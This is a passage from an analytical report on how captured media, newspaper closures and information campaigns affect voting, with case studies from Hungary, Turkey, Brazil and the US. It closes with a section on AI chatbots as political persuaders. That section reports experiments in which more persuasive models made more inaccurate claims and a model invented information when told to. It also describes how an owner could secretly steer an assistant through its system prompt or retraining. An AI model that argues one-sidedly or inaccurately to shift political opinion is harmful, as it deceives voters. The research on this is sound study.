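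Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, reanalysed the data and divided the readers as follows:

- 49.4 per cent would have voted Labour anyway.
- 41.7 per cent did not vote Labour despite the endorsement.
- 8.9 per cent voted Labour because of it.

The persuasion rate is therefore 8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 41.7), or nearly 18 per cent. But the survey included only 211 readers of these newspapers, and Jun and Lee's rough calculation from one of the original estimates gives a range of 4 to 30 per cent. The newspapers may also have switched because their readers were already turning to Labour. Comparing similar people reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If about an eighth of voters read these newspapers, as in the survey, the endorsements gained Labour little more than one percentage point overall in an election it won by more than 12.

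More surprisingly, entertainment programmes changed votes in Italy. Silvio Berlusconi's television channels spread across the country in the early 1980s, broadcasting films, quiz shows and soap operas. He entered politics only in 1994. The economists Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that could receive the channels early with towns that got them later. The timing depended partly on hills and the position of transmitters. In 1994, Berlusconi's party did roughly a percentage point better in the early towns, and the difference lasted for five elections.

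The effect was concentrated among people who were children or elderly when the channels arrived, the groups that watched the most television. Those who watched as children later scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests and took less part in civic life. Durante and colleagues infer that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple style of campaigning. Older viewers seem to have grown attached to his channels and kept watching them after they began broadcasting news in the 1990s. Discounting biased news would not have protected viewers from either process, and a regulator checking the balance of political coverage in the 1980s would have found nothing wrong.

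### Whether audiences defend themselves

People who notice that a channel has become biased can stop watching it. Durante and another economist, Brian Knight, studied what Italian viewers did after Berlusconi, who already had his own channels, won the 2001 election and gained influence over public television. The main public news programmes moved to the right. Left-leaning viewers watched them less and turned to the third public channel, which the left still controlled, while right-leaning viewers watched public television more. Because fewer left-leaning people heard the new message, the change in coverage probably moved fewer votes than it would have if they had kept watching.

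This defence works only if viewers notice the change and have another news source to switch to. In the study of 216 station acquisitions, American viewers barely reacted when new owners changed their local television news. Bias on a national channel after a change of government is easier to spot than a local station's drift towards covering national politics.

People can also defend themselves by not believing what they hear. If viewers had first mistaken Fox for a neutral source and then learned to discount it, its effect should have faded as the channel's politics became well known. DellaVigna and Kaplan looked for such a decline between 2000 and 2004 and found none.

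In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular Fox News viewers and paid a randomly chosen group of about 300 to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week for a month. The participants were mostly committed conservatives, yet watching CNN changed what they knew and some of what they thought. They became more likely to know that COVID-19 could cause lasting illness, and less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot. Many also came to accept that Fox would not report it if Donald Trump did something bad.

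Most participants went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the effects faded. The experiment suggests that partisan viewers can learn from an opposing channel but will seldom choose to watch it. It also suggests that Fox influenced its audience partly through the subjects it left out. Omissions are harder for viewers to correct for than a slanted story, because viewers do not know what they have missed.

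People who choose like-minded news avoid the other side's propaganda as well as its facts. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed viewers' taste for like-minded news from their model, Democrats watched Fox too, and the whole electorate moved to the right. With that taste included, the two sides moved further apart. A media owner may therefore find it easier to keep supporters loyal than to convert opponents.

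### Why the effects differ

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's comparison of earlier studies helps to separate the reasons. Most of these rates account for turnout, so the simple formula does not reproduce them exactly.

| Message | Difference in vote share | Extra people reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News on cable, 2000 | 0.4 points | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| NTV in Russia, 1999 | 6.3 points | 47% | 7.7% |
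| Free subscription to *The Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | 11.2 points | 94% | 19.5% |
| Surprising newspaper endorsement of Al Gore, Denver, 2000 | 3.1 points | 100% (assumed) | 6.5% |
| *The New York Times*' endorsement of Gore, 2000 | 0.5 points | 100% (assumed) | 2.0% |

The last two rows are both for endorsements of Gore in the same election. Readers expected *The New York Times* to endorse a Democrat, so they learned little about Gore from its endorsement. Readers in Denver had less reason to expect their paper to endorse him, and its endorsement persuaded about three times as large a share of the people it could have persuaded. This fits the earlier argument that people find evidence more convincing when it comes from a source that normally leans the other way. If so, an owner can get the most from a trusted newspaper by using its influence rarely, because readers will discount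 its opinion once they learn to expect it.

The *Washington Post* result comes from a survey of about 1,000 people and is less clear evidence that bias changes votes than it looks. The same experiment gave other households a conservative newspaper, *The Washington Times*, which also raised support for the Democratic candidate. Reading more news may have mattered more than which newspaper people read, perhaps because the news was bad for Republicans that autumn.

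The effect of a biased channel also depends on what else people can watch or read. NTV had less effect on people who followed politics closely or had other sources of news, and more on pensioners, who watched a lot of television. Fox had less effect in towns with more cable channels. Long-standing party loyalty probably reduces the effect as well. The Russian government's party was about three months old at the 1999 election, so few voters could have had a lasting attachment to it, while most Americans had preferred one of the same two parties for years.

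This evidence suggests that a biased outlet would be most dangerous if most people watched and trusted it, in a country with few other sources and weak party loyalties. A single partisan channel in a crowded market would probably move the total vote by a fraction of a percentage point at first, though its influence may build over many years.

### Hungary: sixteen years and a landslide

All these studies measure the effect of one or a few outlets in a country where others remained free. In Hungary, the government controlled most of the media for more than a decade. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won elections in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022, each time with two thirds of parliamentary seats. Captured media cannot explain the first victory, because Fidesz was then in opposition and the governing Socialists had lost credibility after a leak revealed their leader's admission that they had lied to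 win.

Once in office, Fidesz filled the media regulator with its own nominees and made public broadcasting a pro-government outlet. Friendly businessmen bought private outlets and received state advertising in return, the exchange of favours that Szeidl and Szucs measured. In 2018 they gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition law. According to ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026), Fidesz and its allies came to control about 80 per cent of the media market, and friendly outlets received up to 90 per cent of state advertising revenue. Hungary fell from 23rd to 68th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking.

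The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much of people's attention Fidesz controlled, because it is based mostly on revenue, including money the government itself paid. RTL, one of the two largest commercial television channels, remained independent, as did several popular news sites, but they could not match the government's reach in the countryside. In 2022 public television gave the opposition's joint candidate for prime minister five minutes to present his programme.

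On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party that had been dormant until Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz official, took it over in 2024. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) gives Tisza 53.2 per cent of the vote and Fidesz 38.6 per cent, on a record turnout of 79.6 per cent. Fidesz had designed the electoral system for itself, but the system rewards the largest party, which helped Tisza win 141 of the 199 seats. Election observers from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found that the vote was well organised but the campaign had been unfair, partly because public media covered only one side properly.

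### How the opposition reached voters

Magyar first became widely known through a long interview on the independent YouTube channel Partizán in February 2024. The president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse, and Magyar, whose former wife had been justice minister, accused the government of corruption. He then spoke to voters directly through social media and online video. He also toured towns and villages for two years, which is much harder for a government to prevent than an appearance on local radio.

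The visits also made opposition to the government visible, according to the Hungarian lawyer and blogger Ésik (2026) in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*. Local Fidesz leaders controlled public-works jobs and had influence over businesses, so people in small places kept quiet about politics. Many who disliked the government did not know how many of their neighbours agreed until they saw crowds at rallies and Tisza signs in the windows of ordinary houses. The government's control of the news can discourage opponents without changing their minds, and a persuasion rate does not measure that effect.

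Magyar also avoided the left-wing politics that Fidesz's media had spent years attacking. Most earlier challengers had come from a divided left, and pro-government outlets could portray them as a return to the Socialist past. Magyar ran as a patriotic conservative who said Fidesz had betrayed its own promises. Fidesz supporters could therefore turn against the government without changing their political views, and because Magyar had been an insider, his accusations of corruption were harder to dismiss as coming from the usual critics.

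Ésik argues that Fidesz kept most of its supporters and lost because so many previously inactive people voted. *Elections in Hungary*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, lends this some support, reporting that turnout rose most where Tisza was expected to do well. But in the final count Fidesz's vote fell by about a fifth, from more than 3 million in 2022 to 2.46 million, so some of its former voters must have changed sides or stayed at home.

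### Whether capture delayed the defeat

Orbán eventually lost despite captured media, but Fidesz had already won three elections with their help. In 2022 it led by 54 per cent to 34, so about 10 per cent of all voters would have had to switch to the opposition to erase its lead. Nearly all the studies of single outlets found much smaller effects, and only the Russian one comes close. But no study has measured the effect of controlling most of a country's media for twelve years. Fidesz could plausibly have lost earlier with a free press, but a divided opposition and a growing economy might have been enough to keep it in office until 2022.

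The case that biased media changed the outcome is stronger for Fidesz's two-thirds majorities. In both 2014 and 2018 the party won 133 of the 199 seats, exactly the number it needed to change the constitution without other parties' votes. A media effect of one percentage point could have secured that majority in either year, and the majority gave Fidesz the power to rewrite the rules for courts, elections and the media.

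Several other things had also changed by 2026. Hungary had suffered some of the highest inflation in the European Union, its economy had stopped growing, and the EU was withholding about €18 billion over the rule of law and corruption. Government media could blame Brussels or the war in Ukraine, but could not hide prices in the shops. Shortly before the vote, a former police captain told the investigative site Direkt36 in a 90-minute video that the intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza. He said the service had used a police unit that handles child abuse cases to investigate two of the party's computer specialists.

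Direkt36 was the kind of free outlet that Besley and Prat thought could defeat media capture, but its interview probably came too late to explain much of the result, since independent polls had shown for months that Tisza was gaining support. The economy, the scandals and Magyar's candidacy all affected the same election, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Hungary's election suggests that a captured press can fail to keep a government in power when all of these coincide, but it is much weaker evidence that any one of them would have been enough.

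### Rebuilding the media

Magyar's government took office in May and suspended news programmes on public television and radio. Viewers saw a written apology for years of lies. The news later returned under mostly new management. Komarova (2026) reports in *Hungary* that a law passed that summer merged the state fund that had employed public media staff with the public broadcaster, created a new supervisory board and restored the national news agency's autonomy. Parliament also changed the media regulator so that the governing party now nominates half of its members and the opposition parties nominate the other half.

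The government has also dismantled the office that centrally distributed state advertising. Scores of pro-Fidesz outlets and online commentators have since cut back or closed. Many had probably needed government money to survive, as Besley and Prat's model would predict. Ending the payments changed the media market faster than breaking up companies would have.

A delegation of press freedom organisations that visited Budapest in November welcomed the changes but found important gaps. Media ownership is still concentrated, the state and its companies have no clear rules yet for choosing where to advertise, and public media face large budget cuts. The government has also proposed bringing back a tax on advertising, which the new regulator opposes because it could hurt independent outlets. Tisza has enough seats to change any of these laws again without the opposition's votes, so press freedom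 in Hungary will depend partly on the goodwill of the party in power until the safeguards are harder to remove.

### Turkey, where the incumbent survived

In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan faced conditions in 2023 that looked at least as bad as Orbán's. Official inflation had passed 85 per cent the previous autumn, and an earthquake in February had killed more than 50,000 people and exposed years of lax building control. Erdoğan's allies owned most of the national media. According to an opposition member of the broadcasting regulator, the state news channel gave Erdoğan more than 32 hours of coverage that April and gave his main rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, 32 minutes.

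Erdoğan won the run-off in May by 52.2 per cent to 47.8. If 2.2 per cent of voters had switched from him to Kılıçdaroğlu, he would have lost. Suppose pro-government television reached half of all voters, and half of those would otherwise have opposed him. The persuasion rate needed to gain 2.2 points is then

2.2% ÷ (50% × 50%) = 8.8%,

which is close to the estimate for NTV. The required rate would be higher if most viewers of these channels already supported Erdoğan, as seems likely. Even so, biased media could quite possibly have decided this election, whereas in Hungary the challenger won by 14.6 points and had a much larger margin to absorb their effect.

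Erdoğan had advantages besides media control. He raised the minimum wage and let more than two million people retire early. In December 2022 a court had sentenced Ekrem İmamoğlu, the popular mayor of Istanbul, to prison and a ban from politics. The sentence was under appeal, but it made him a risky choice as the opposition's candidate. Kılıçdaroğlu led a coalition of parties that agreed on little besides removing Erdoğan, and he had no background in the governing party that might have reassured its voters. Ten months after the presidential election, with the media still largely in the hands of Erdoğan's allies and inflation still high, the party Kılıçdaroğlu had led won more votes than Erdoğan's in nationwide local elections, and İmamoğlu was re-elected mayor of Istanbul.

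## Whether voters punish bad government

A government can survive bad results, as Erdoğan's did in Turkey. For bad results to bring it down, enough voters have to learn about them, blame the right politicians, care enough to change their vote and have an acceptable alternative.

A failure at any of these steps can keep a government in office. Suppose a party normally wins 54 per cent of the vote in a two-party race. If half of its supporters hear about a scandal, half of those blame the party, and a fifth of those switch to its rival, the party loses 2.7 points and still wins with 51.3 per cent. If all its supporters heard about it, the party would lose 5.4 points and be defeated with 48.6 per cent.

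### Audits and radio in Brazil

In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how their mayors had spent federal money. Teams of auditors spent about ten days in each town, and the government published what they found. São Francisco do Conde, for example, had paid R$5 million for nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million, and the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

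The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited before the October 2004 elections and which they visited afterwards. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare mayors whose voters had an audit report before the election with equally corrupt mayors whose voters did not. They studied 373 mayors who could stand for a second term.

On average, mayors whose audit reports were published before the election were re-elected 3.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines mayors whose reports helped them with mayors whose reports hurt them. Among those audited before the election, 53 per cent of mayors with a clean report won another term, compared with about 20 per cent of those with three violations. Among those audited afterwards, about 40 per cent won, almost regardless of what the auditors later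 found. Voters seem to have expected about one violation, and to have rewarded mayors with fewer and punished those with more.

The reports affected elections much more in towns with local radio, the main source of political news in small towns. A report of three violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 16.1 points in towns with one local AM station, but by only 3.7 points in towns with none. Where there was a station, a clean report raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. Radio stations were not assigned to towns by lottery, but the pattern remained when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in population, education and other media.

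These estimates are imprecise. Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate is that a mayor lost 7 points for each additional violation, but it excludes eleven towns with more than five violations and is statistically significant only by a weaker standard than researchers usually require. Including those towns reduces the estimate to 3.8 points, and it is no longer significant.

### Newspapers that cover somebody else's representative

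Voters in the United States may read a newspaper every day and still learn little about their own member of Congress, because the areas where newspapers sell have little to do with electoral boundaries. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used this mismatch to measure the effects of press coverage. In one Missouri district, some people read the *St. Joseph News-Press*, which had 93 per cent of its readers there and so had good reason to cover the district's representative. Others read *The Kansas City Star*, which had only 18 per cent of its readers in the district.

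The researchers scored each area by averaging these percentages, weighted by each newspaper's share of local sales. If a county's readers divided equally between the two newspapers, its score would be

½ × 93% + ½ × 18% = 55.5%.

About 31 per cent of Americans could name a candidate for the House of Representatives in their district. Moving from the lowest score to the highest raised the chance that someone could do this by about 28 percentage points, roughly the gap between people who left education after grade school and people who had been to college. The effect also appeared when new boundaries moved a county into a district that its newspapers covered more closely, or less closely, than the old one. People in high-scoring areas were no better at naming their senators, so they were probably not just more interested in politics.

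Representatives who received more coverage more often testified at congressional hearings and voted against their party, and their areas received more federal money. This suggests that politicians work harder for their constituents when somebody is watching, though winning money for one district is not always good for the country.

Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, found much the same for state legislators, whom only 10 per cent of voters could name. Moderate candidates gained about 16 per cent more votes from their moderation where coverage was one standard deviation stronger. Legislators with more coverage also sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and took positions closer to those of their district's median voter.

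However, Myers also found that press coverage increased incumbents' advantage, so better-informed voters do not necessarily remove more politicians. Incumbents may have earned this advantage by working harder, or voters may have preferred a familiar name.

### When local newspapers shrink or close

American newspapers have lost much of their ability to provide this coverage. Around 2000, they earned on average 30 per cent of their revenue from classified advertisements, which the website Craigslist then largely took over. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) compares places that Craigslist reached at different times between 1995 and 2009, and newspapers that depended on classifieds to different degrees. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*,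 newspapers that lost this revenue mostly cut local political news, the coverage that accountability depends on, while sports and entertainment writers largely kept their jobs. Voting then became more partisan.

It is harder to establish whether corruption rises when a newspaper closes. Matherly and Greenwood (2023) compared federal court districts that lost a major daily newspaper with districts that did not, and found that prosecutors brought more corruption charges after a closure. In Columbia Journalism Review, they report the same pattern in Brazil, which lost 65 daily newspapers between 2011 and 2021. But Usher and Kim-Leffingwell (2024), in *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark*, found no significant relationship between newspaper employment and corruption prosecutions. They did find more prosecutions where there were nonprofit news outlets, and took this as a sign that the outlets helped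 hold officials to account.

The two studies thus treat a rise in prosecutions as evidence of opposite things. Prosecutions alone cannot show whether corruption rose or fell, because they also depend on how much of it prosecutors discover. Suppose officials in a district commit 100 corrupt acts a year and prosecutors discover 20 of them. If the newspaper closes, officials might commit 150, but prosecutors, with no reporters to help them, might discover only one in ten. Charges would then fall from 20 to 15 even though corruption had risen by half.

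Borrowing costs provide a separate test, because lenders lose money if a local government is badly run. The campaign group Rebuild Local News reports in *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* that the economists Gao, Lee and Murphy found local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a newspaper closed in a county that already had weak coverage. Costs did not rise in similar neighbouring counties that still had robust coverage. On a debt of $100 million, the increase is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. That is small, but it is hard to explain by changes in what prosecutors notice.

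### Why information sometimes changes nothing

If voters punish bad politicians once they know about them, telling voters directly should help. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of six coordinated randomised trials of this idea, known as Metaketa I, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Within two months of an election, researchers gave randomly chosen voters accurate information about their politicians through leaflets, text messages or videos. They had published their hypotheses and methods in advance and committed to reporting the results whatever they were.

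The information had no detectable effect on how people voted. Among people who received worse news than they had expected, support for the incumbent rose by 0.36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers analysed the data in nearly 19,000 other ways, and fewer than 1 per cent of them showed a significant effect of bad news on vote choice.

These results and the Brazilian audits conflict less than they first appear to. Ferraz and Finan also found no significant average effect on re-election, and their larger estimates are for mayors who were worse than voters expected. They also mostly measured whether mayors won, whereas the trials measured individual votes, and a small change in votes can unseat many politicians. Suppose mayors' expected vote shares are spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent in two-candidate races. If a bad report lowers each mayor's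 share by 2 points, those who would have won with 50 to 52 per cent now lose, and they make up a tenth of all the mayors. The trials' margin of error does not rule out a 2-point loss.

Voters' existing beliefs also matter. Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2022), who ran the Mexican trial, gave voters leaflets showing what share of the money meant for poor communities their local government had misspent. The average was 21 per cent, yet the leaflets raised the governing party's vote by about 2 points. The gain was concentrated in places where voters already thought the party was corrupt. A voter who assumed the mayor had misused half of the money might take 21 per cent as good news, so honest reporting may help a moderately corrupt politician in a very corrupt country.

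The way information reaches people may explain much of the remaining difference. Someone who reads a leaflet does not know whether the neighbours got one, whereas a radio programme reaches the whole town, people talk about it, and rival candidates can use it. In the Brazilian town of Viçosa, the challenger displayed the audit report on a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes. Three of the Metaketa teams also tried presenting information at public meetings. This had a large effect when the news was good but none when it was bad, and most of the effect came from a single trial. It is plausible that information works better when it is public, but this has not been proven.

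On average, the information in the trials did not change what people thought of their politicians' honesty or effort. Voters can therefore receive a fact in a leaflet without learning anything from it. For the five-link chain, this means a free website with accurate figures about a tax break is a weak substitute for a news outlet that many people follow and believe.

### Blaming the right politician

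Voters who know that something has gone wrong may still punish somebody who had nothing to do with it. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that this happens often. Their most famous example is from July 1916, when sharks killed four people in New Jersey and frightened tourists away from its beaches. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about 3 percentage points that November, though no president could have prevented them.

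Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall disputed this in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They compared fatal shark attacks throughout American history with county election results from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect on the vote for the president's party. They also showed that the New Jersey result depended on choices such as which counties to include. Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks kill one person and do little economic damage, whereas the 1916 attacks ruined a summer's trade for whole towns. If that is right, the claim rests on one election in four beach counties, where many other things could have moved the vote by 3 points.

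Achen and Bartels also found that voters punish presidents for droughts and floods, and estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. But voters can also judge officials by how they respond to a disaster. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves, in *Make It Rain?* (2011), found that voters did punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded much more strongly to what those officials did about it. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, evidently because many voters could tell which of the two had let them down.

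Voters seem less likely to reward a government for preventing harm than for relieving it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared votes in American counties with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A government that neglects flood defences can therefore still win votes by handing out relief after a flood.

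This gives politicians a reason to neglect prevention even if voters are well informed about the disaster itself. But the comparison is limited because relief gives people money and flood defences do not. Voters may be responding to the money as much as to the visibility of the problem.

### Whether voters will leave their own party

The next obstacle is loyalty. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik studied it in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking a representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. The candidates had different parties, policies and backgrounds, and some took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

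Candidates who took such a position lost 11.7 per cent of the vote on average. The loss fell to 3.5 per cent in contests that resembled real elections, where the candidates belonged to different parties and disagreed about policy in the usual ways. People with strong party loyalties or extreme policy views were the least willing to punish their own side. A loss of 3.5 points would defeat a candidate who expected to win by 52 to 48, but not one who expected to win by 58 to 42.

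Graham and Svolik also studied a real case. In May 2017 Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Montana's only House seat, assaulted a reporter the evening before the election, when many people had already voted by post. A comparison of the postal votes with those cast on election day suggested that the assault reduced his support mainly in politically moderate areas, though he still won.

Later research supports the finding that few voters switch, but researchers disagree about why. Svolik and others ran similar experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023), and found that supporters of illiberal right-wing parties were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates. Suthan Krishnarajan argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) that many people do not knowingly sacrifice democracy for their party, because when they like a policy, they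 tend to see the conduct behind it as democratic. If so, part of the problem is that voters do not recognise undemocratic conduct, and appeals to put democracy before party would not persuade those who think they already do.

It is also unclear whether reducing hostility between the parties would help. In experiments, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) made Americans dislike the other party less, but found no sign that this made participants more willing to hold their own party's politicians to account.

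Surveys about imaginary candidates may also overstate how much voters punish corruption. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, combined earlier experiments and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in surveys but nothing in field experiments. People may want to appear principled in a survey, and rejecting an imaginary candidate has no consequences for them. Incerti warns that field experiments can understate the effect, because many of the people sent a leaflet never read it.

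Real elections suggest a penalty between these extremes. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that Republicans who ran for statewide office in 2022 after denying the 2020 presidential election result did roughly 2 to 3 points worse than other Republicans. That is close to Graham and Svolik's lower figure. It was enough to matter in the most closely divided states, but not to threaten a candidate in a safe one. The candidates who denied the result may also have been weaker in other ways, so some of the difference may not be punishment for the denial.

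### Having somebody else to vote for

Some voters who want to punish a politician find that the alternative is no better. Both candidates in São Paulo's 2008 mayoral run-off had corruption convictions. De Figueiredo, Hidalgo and Kasahara sent leaflets about the convictions to randomly chosen areas. Arias and colleagues list this among several experiments in which such information had little effect on the incumbent's prospects, and among those in which it seemed to make people less likely to vote.

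An earlier experiment in Mexico, described in EGAP's *Brief 17*, had a similar result. In 2009 researchers distributed information about corruption in twelve municipalities in three states. Evidence of severe corruption reduced turnout, and the challengers lost more votes than the incumbents' parties did. One explanation is that people concluded the whole system was corrupt and no challenger could change it. Arias and colleagues did not find this loss of confidence in their own trial, where reports of middling corruption lowered turnout by about 1 point and surprisingly good or bad reports raised it by about half a point.

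Weak local news can also leave voters with fewer candidates. Rubado and Jennings, in *When local newspapers suffer, so do local elections*, found less political competition in American areas where newspapers had cut more staff. A potential challenger has less reason to run if nobody will report on the campaign, and angry voters can't replace a mayor who runs unopposed.

Loyalty and choice also affect each other. A conservative who would never vote for the left might still abandon a corrupt conservative government for another conservative, as some Fidesz voters apparently did in Hungary. Graham and Svolik's 3.5 per cent therefore depends on how far voters have to move politically to punish their own side.

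### Visible harm and slow shifts of power

All this suggests that voters punish governments most reliably for harm that they experience themselves or that everybody hears about at once, and when there is a rival they can accept. Many of the changes in the five-link chain do not cause harm of this kind. A falling labour share, a tax exemption for servers or a change in who owns a television station may matter a great deal in the long run, but most voters would not feel any immediate harm from them.

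Texas's exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion, a little over $100 for each of the state's about 31 million residents, but nobody receives a bill for it. If electricity prices rose enough to cost people the same amount, every household would see the increase. That visibility helps to explain why voters rejected data centres in ballot measures in 2026.

Voters find slow changes hard to judge even when the figures are public. In *Substituting the End for the Whole* (2014), Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found that Americans want to judge a president by the economy over the whole term but actually judge mostly by the election year, because that information is easiest to get. When the researchers gave people a simple total for the full term, this bias largely disappeared. This suggests that voters can take slow changes into account if somebody adds them up. A government that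 expects nobody to do so can let wages fall behind profits for three years and arrange good economic news for the fourth.

The consequences of a policy may also appear only after the next election, so voters have to judge what politicians do rather than how it turns out. Prat and Strömberg explain that this can make politicians behave worse. An official who privately knows that an unpopular AI safety rule is necessary may drop it, because voters would take it as a sign of incompetence long before they could see its benefits. If the media cover only some of a politician's tasks, the politician also has reason to neglect the others. More coverage of visible problems could in principle leave less attention for technical ones.

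There is only moderate evidence that voters generally punish visible harm more than slow harm. Healy and Malhotra's comparison of disaster relief with preparation supports this most directly, but it covers one kind of policy in one country. No study discussed here compares how the same voters respond to sudden and gradual harms of equal severity. Hungary fits the pattern, since Fidesz lost only after inflation and scandals had reached nearly everyone, but a divided opposition could explain its earlier victories equally well. There are also exceptions. Republican candidates lost votes in 2022 for denying an election result, although the denial did not affect voters' living expenses. The Brazilian mayors lost office over false receipts and rigged contracts, which most residents could not have noticed until auditors found them and a radio station explained them.

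The accountability that remains is therefore useful but narrow. Voters would probably remove a government that allowed AI to cause sudden mass unemployment, provided that the next election was reasonably fair and they had another party to turn to. They would be much less likely to punish one that let the owners of AI gain a little more influence each year while most people's pay kept rising. Voters would rely largely on journalists, auditors and rival politicians to notice that gradual change, which gives the owners a reason to want influence over all three.

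## Chatbots and social media feeds as channels of political influence

Journalists and rival politicians can criticise a newspaper's slant because they can all read the same edition. When an AI assistant answers a question about a tax plan, usually only the person who asked sees the answer, and somebody else may get a different one. Social media feeds are similar, since a program chooses and ranks the posts separately for each user. An outsider has to collect many examples to find out whether the answers or the ranking favour one side, and the company can change either without telling anybody.

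The owner of an AI assistant also needs less cooperation than the owner of a news channel. Bolloré needed years of appointments and resignations to change a channel's editorial line. An AI assistant's owner can edit its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and the change reaches every user at once. The company can also retrain the model, which leaves no written instruction for anyone to find.

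### How many people get political news this way

Few people rely on chatbots for news yet. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of respondents to its international survey use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent call chatbots their main source. Use is highest among young people and among those who already follow the news closely and so should be harder to mislead.

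The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. Many more see AI answers without looking for them, since 65 per cent of Americans at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search engines.

A few companies run the most popular assistants, but a large share of a small market gives an owner little influence. If 10 per cent of people used assistants and got a fifth of their news from them, all assistants together would have an attention share of 2 per cent by Prat's measure. If 60 per cent of people got half of their news from assistants, that share would be 30 per cent, and a company with two thirds of the market would have 20 per cent.

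### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

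The average setting moved opinion by 9.4 points. Some changes to the models mattered much more than others:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used in training | 1.6 points |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
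| Replacing one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a later one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

Personal information added very little to AI's persuasiveness in the British experiments, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues saw no clear benefit from conversation either, but in the British experiments a conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message did.

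More persuasive models were also less accurate. Combining the most effective settings would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. In those settings, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. In the average setting, it made between five and six claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate.

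The errors do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably arise because a model that has to supply more and more facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a law against false political claims would make chatbots only slightly less persuasive, because they could still win people over with a one-sided selection of true claims, as Downs expected human persuaders to do.

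*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of chatbots during real campaigns. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 citizens talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in the two previous elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

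A shift of 3.9 points on such a scale does not mean that 3.9 per cent of people changed their vote. Somebody whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and they had agreed to take part. A campaign would first have to find voters willing to talk to the AI.

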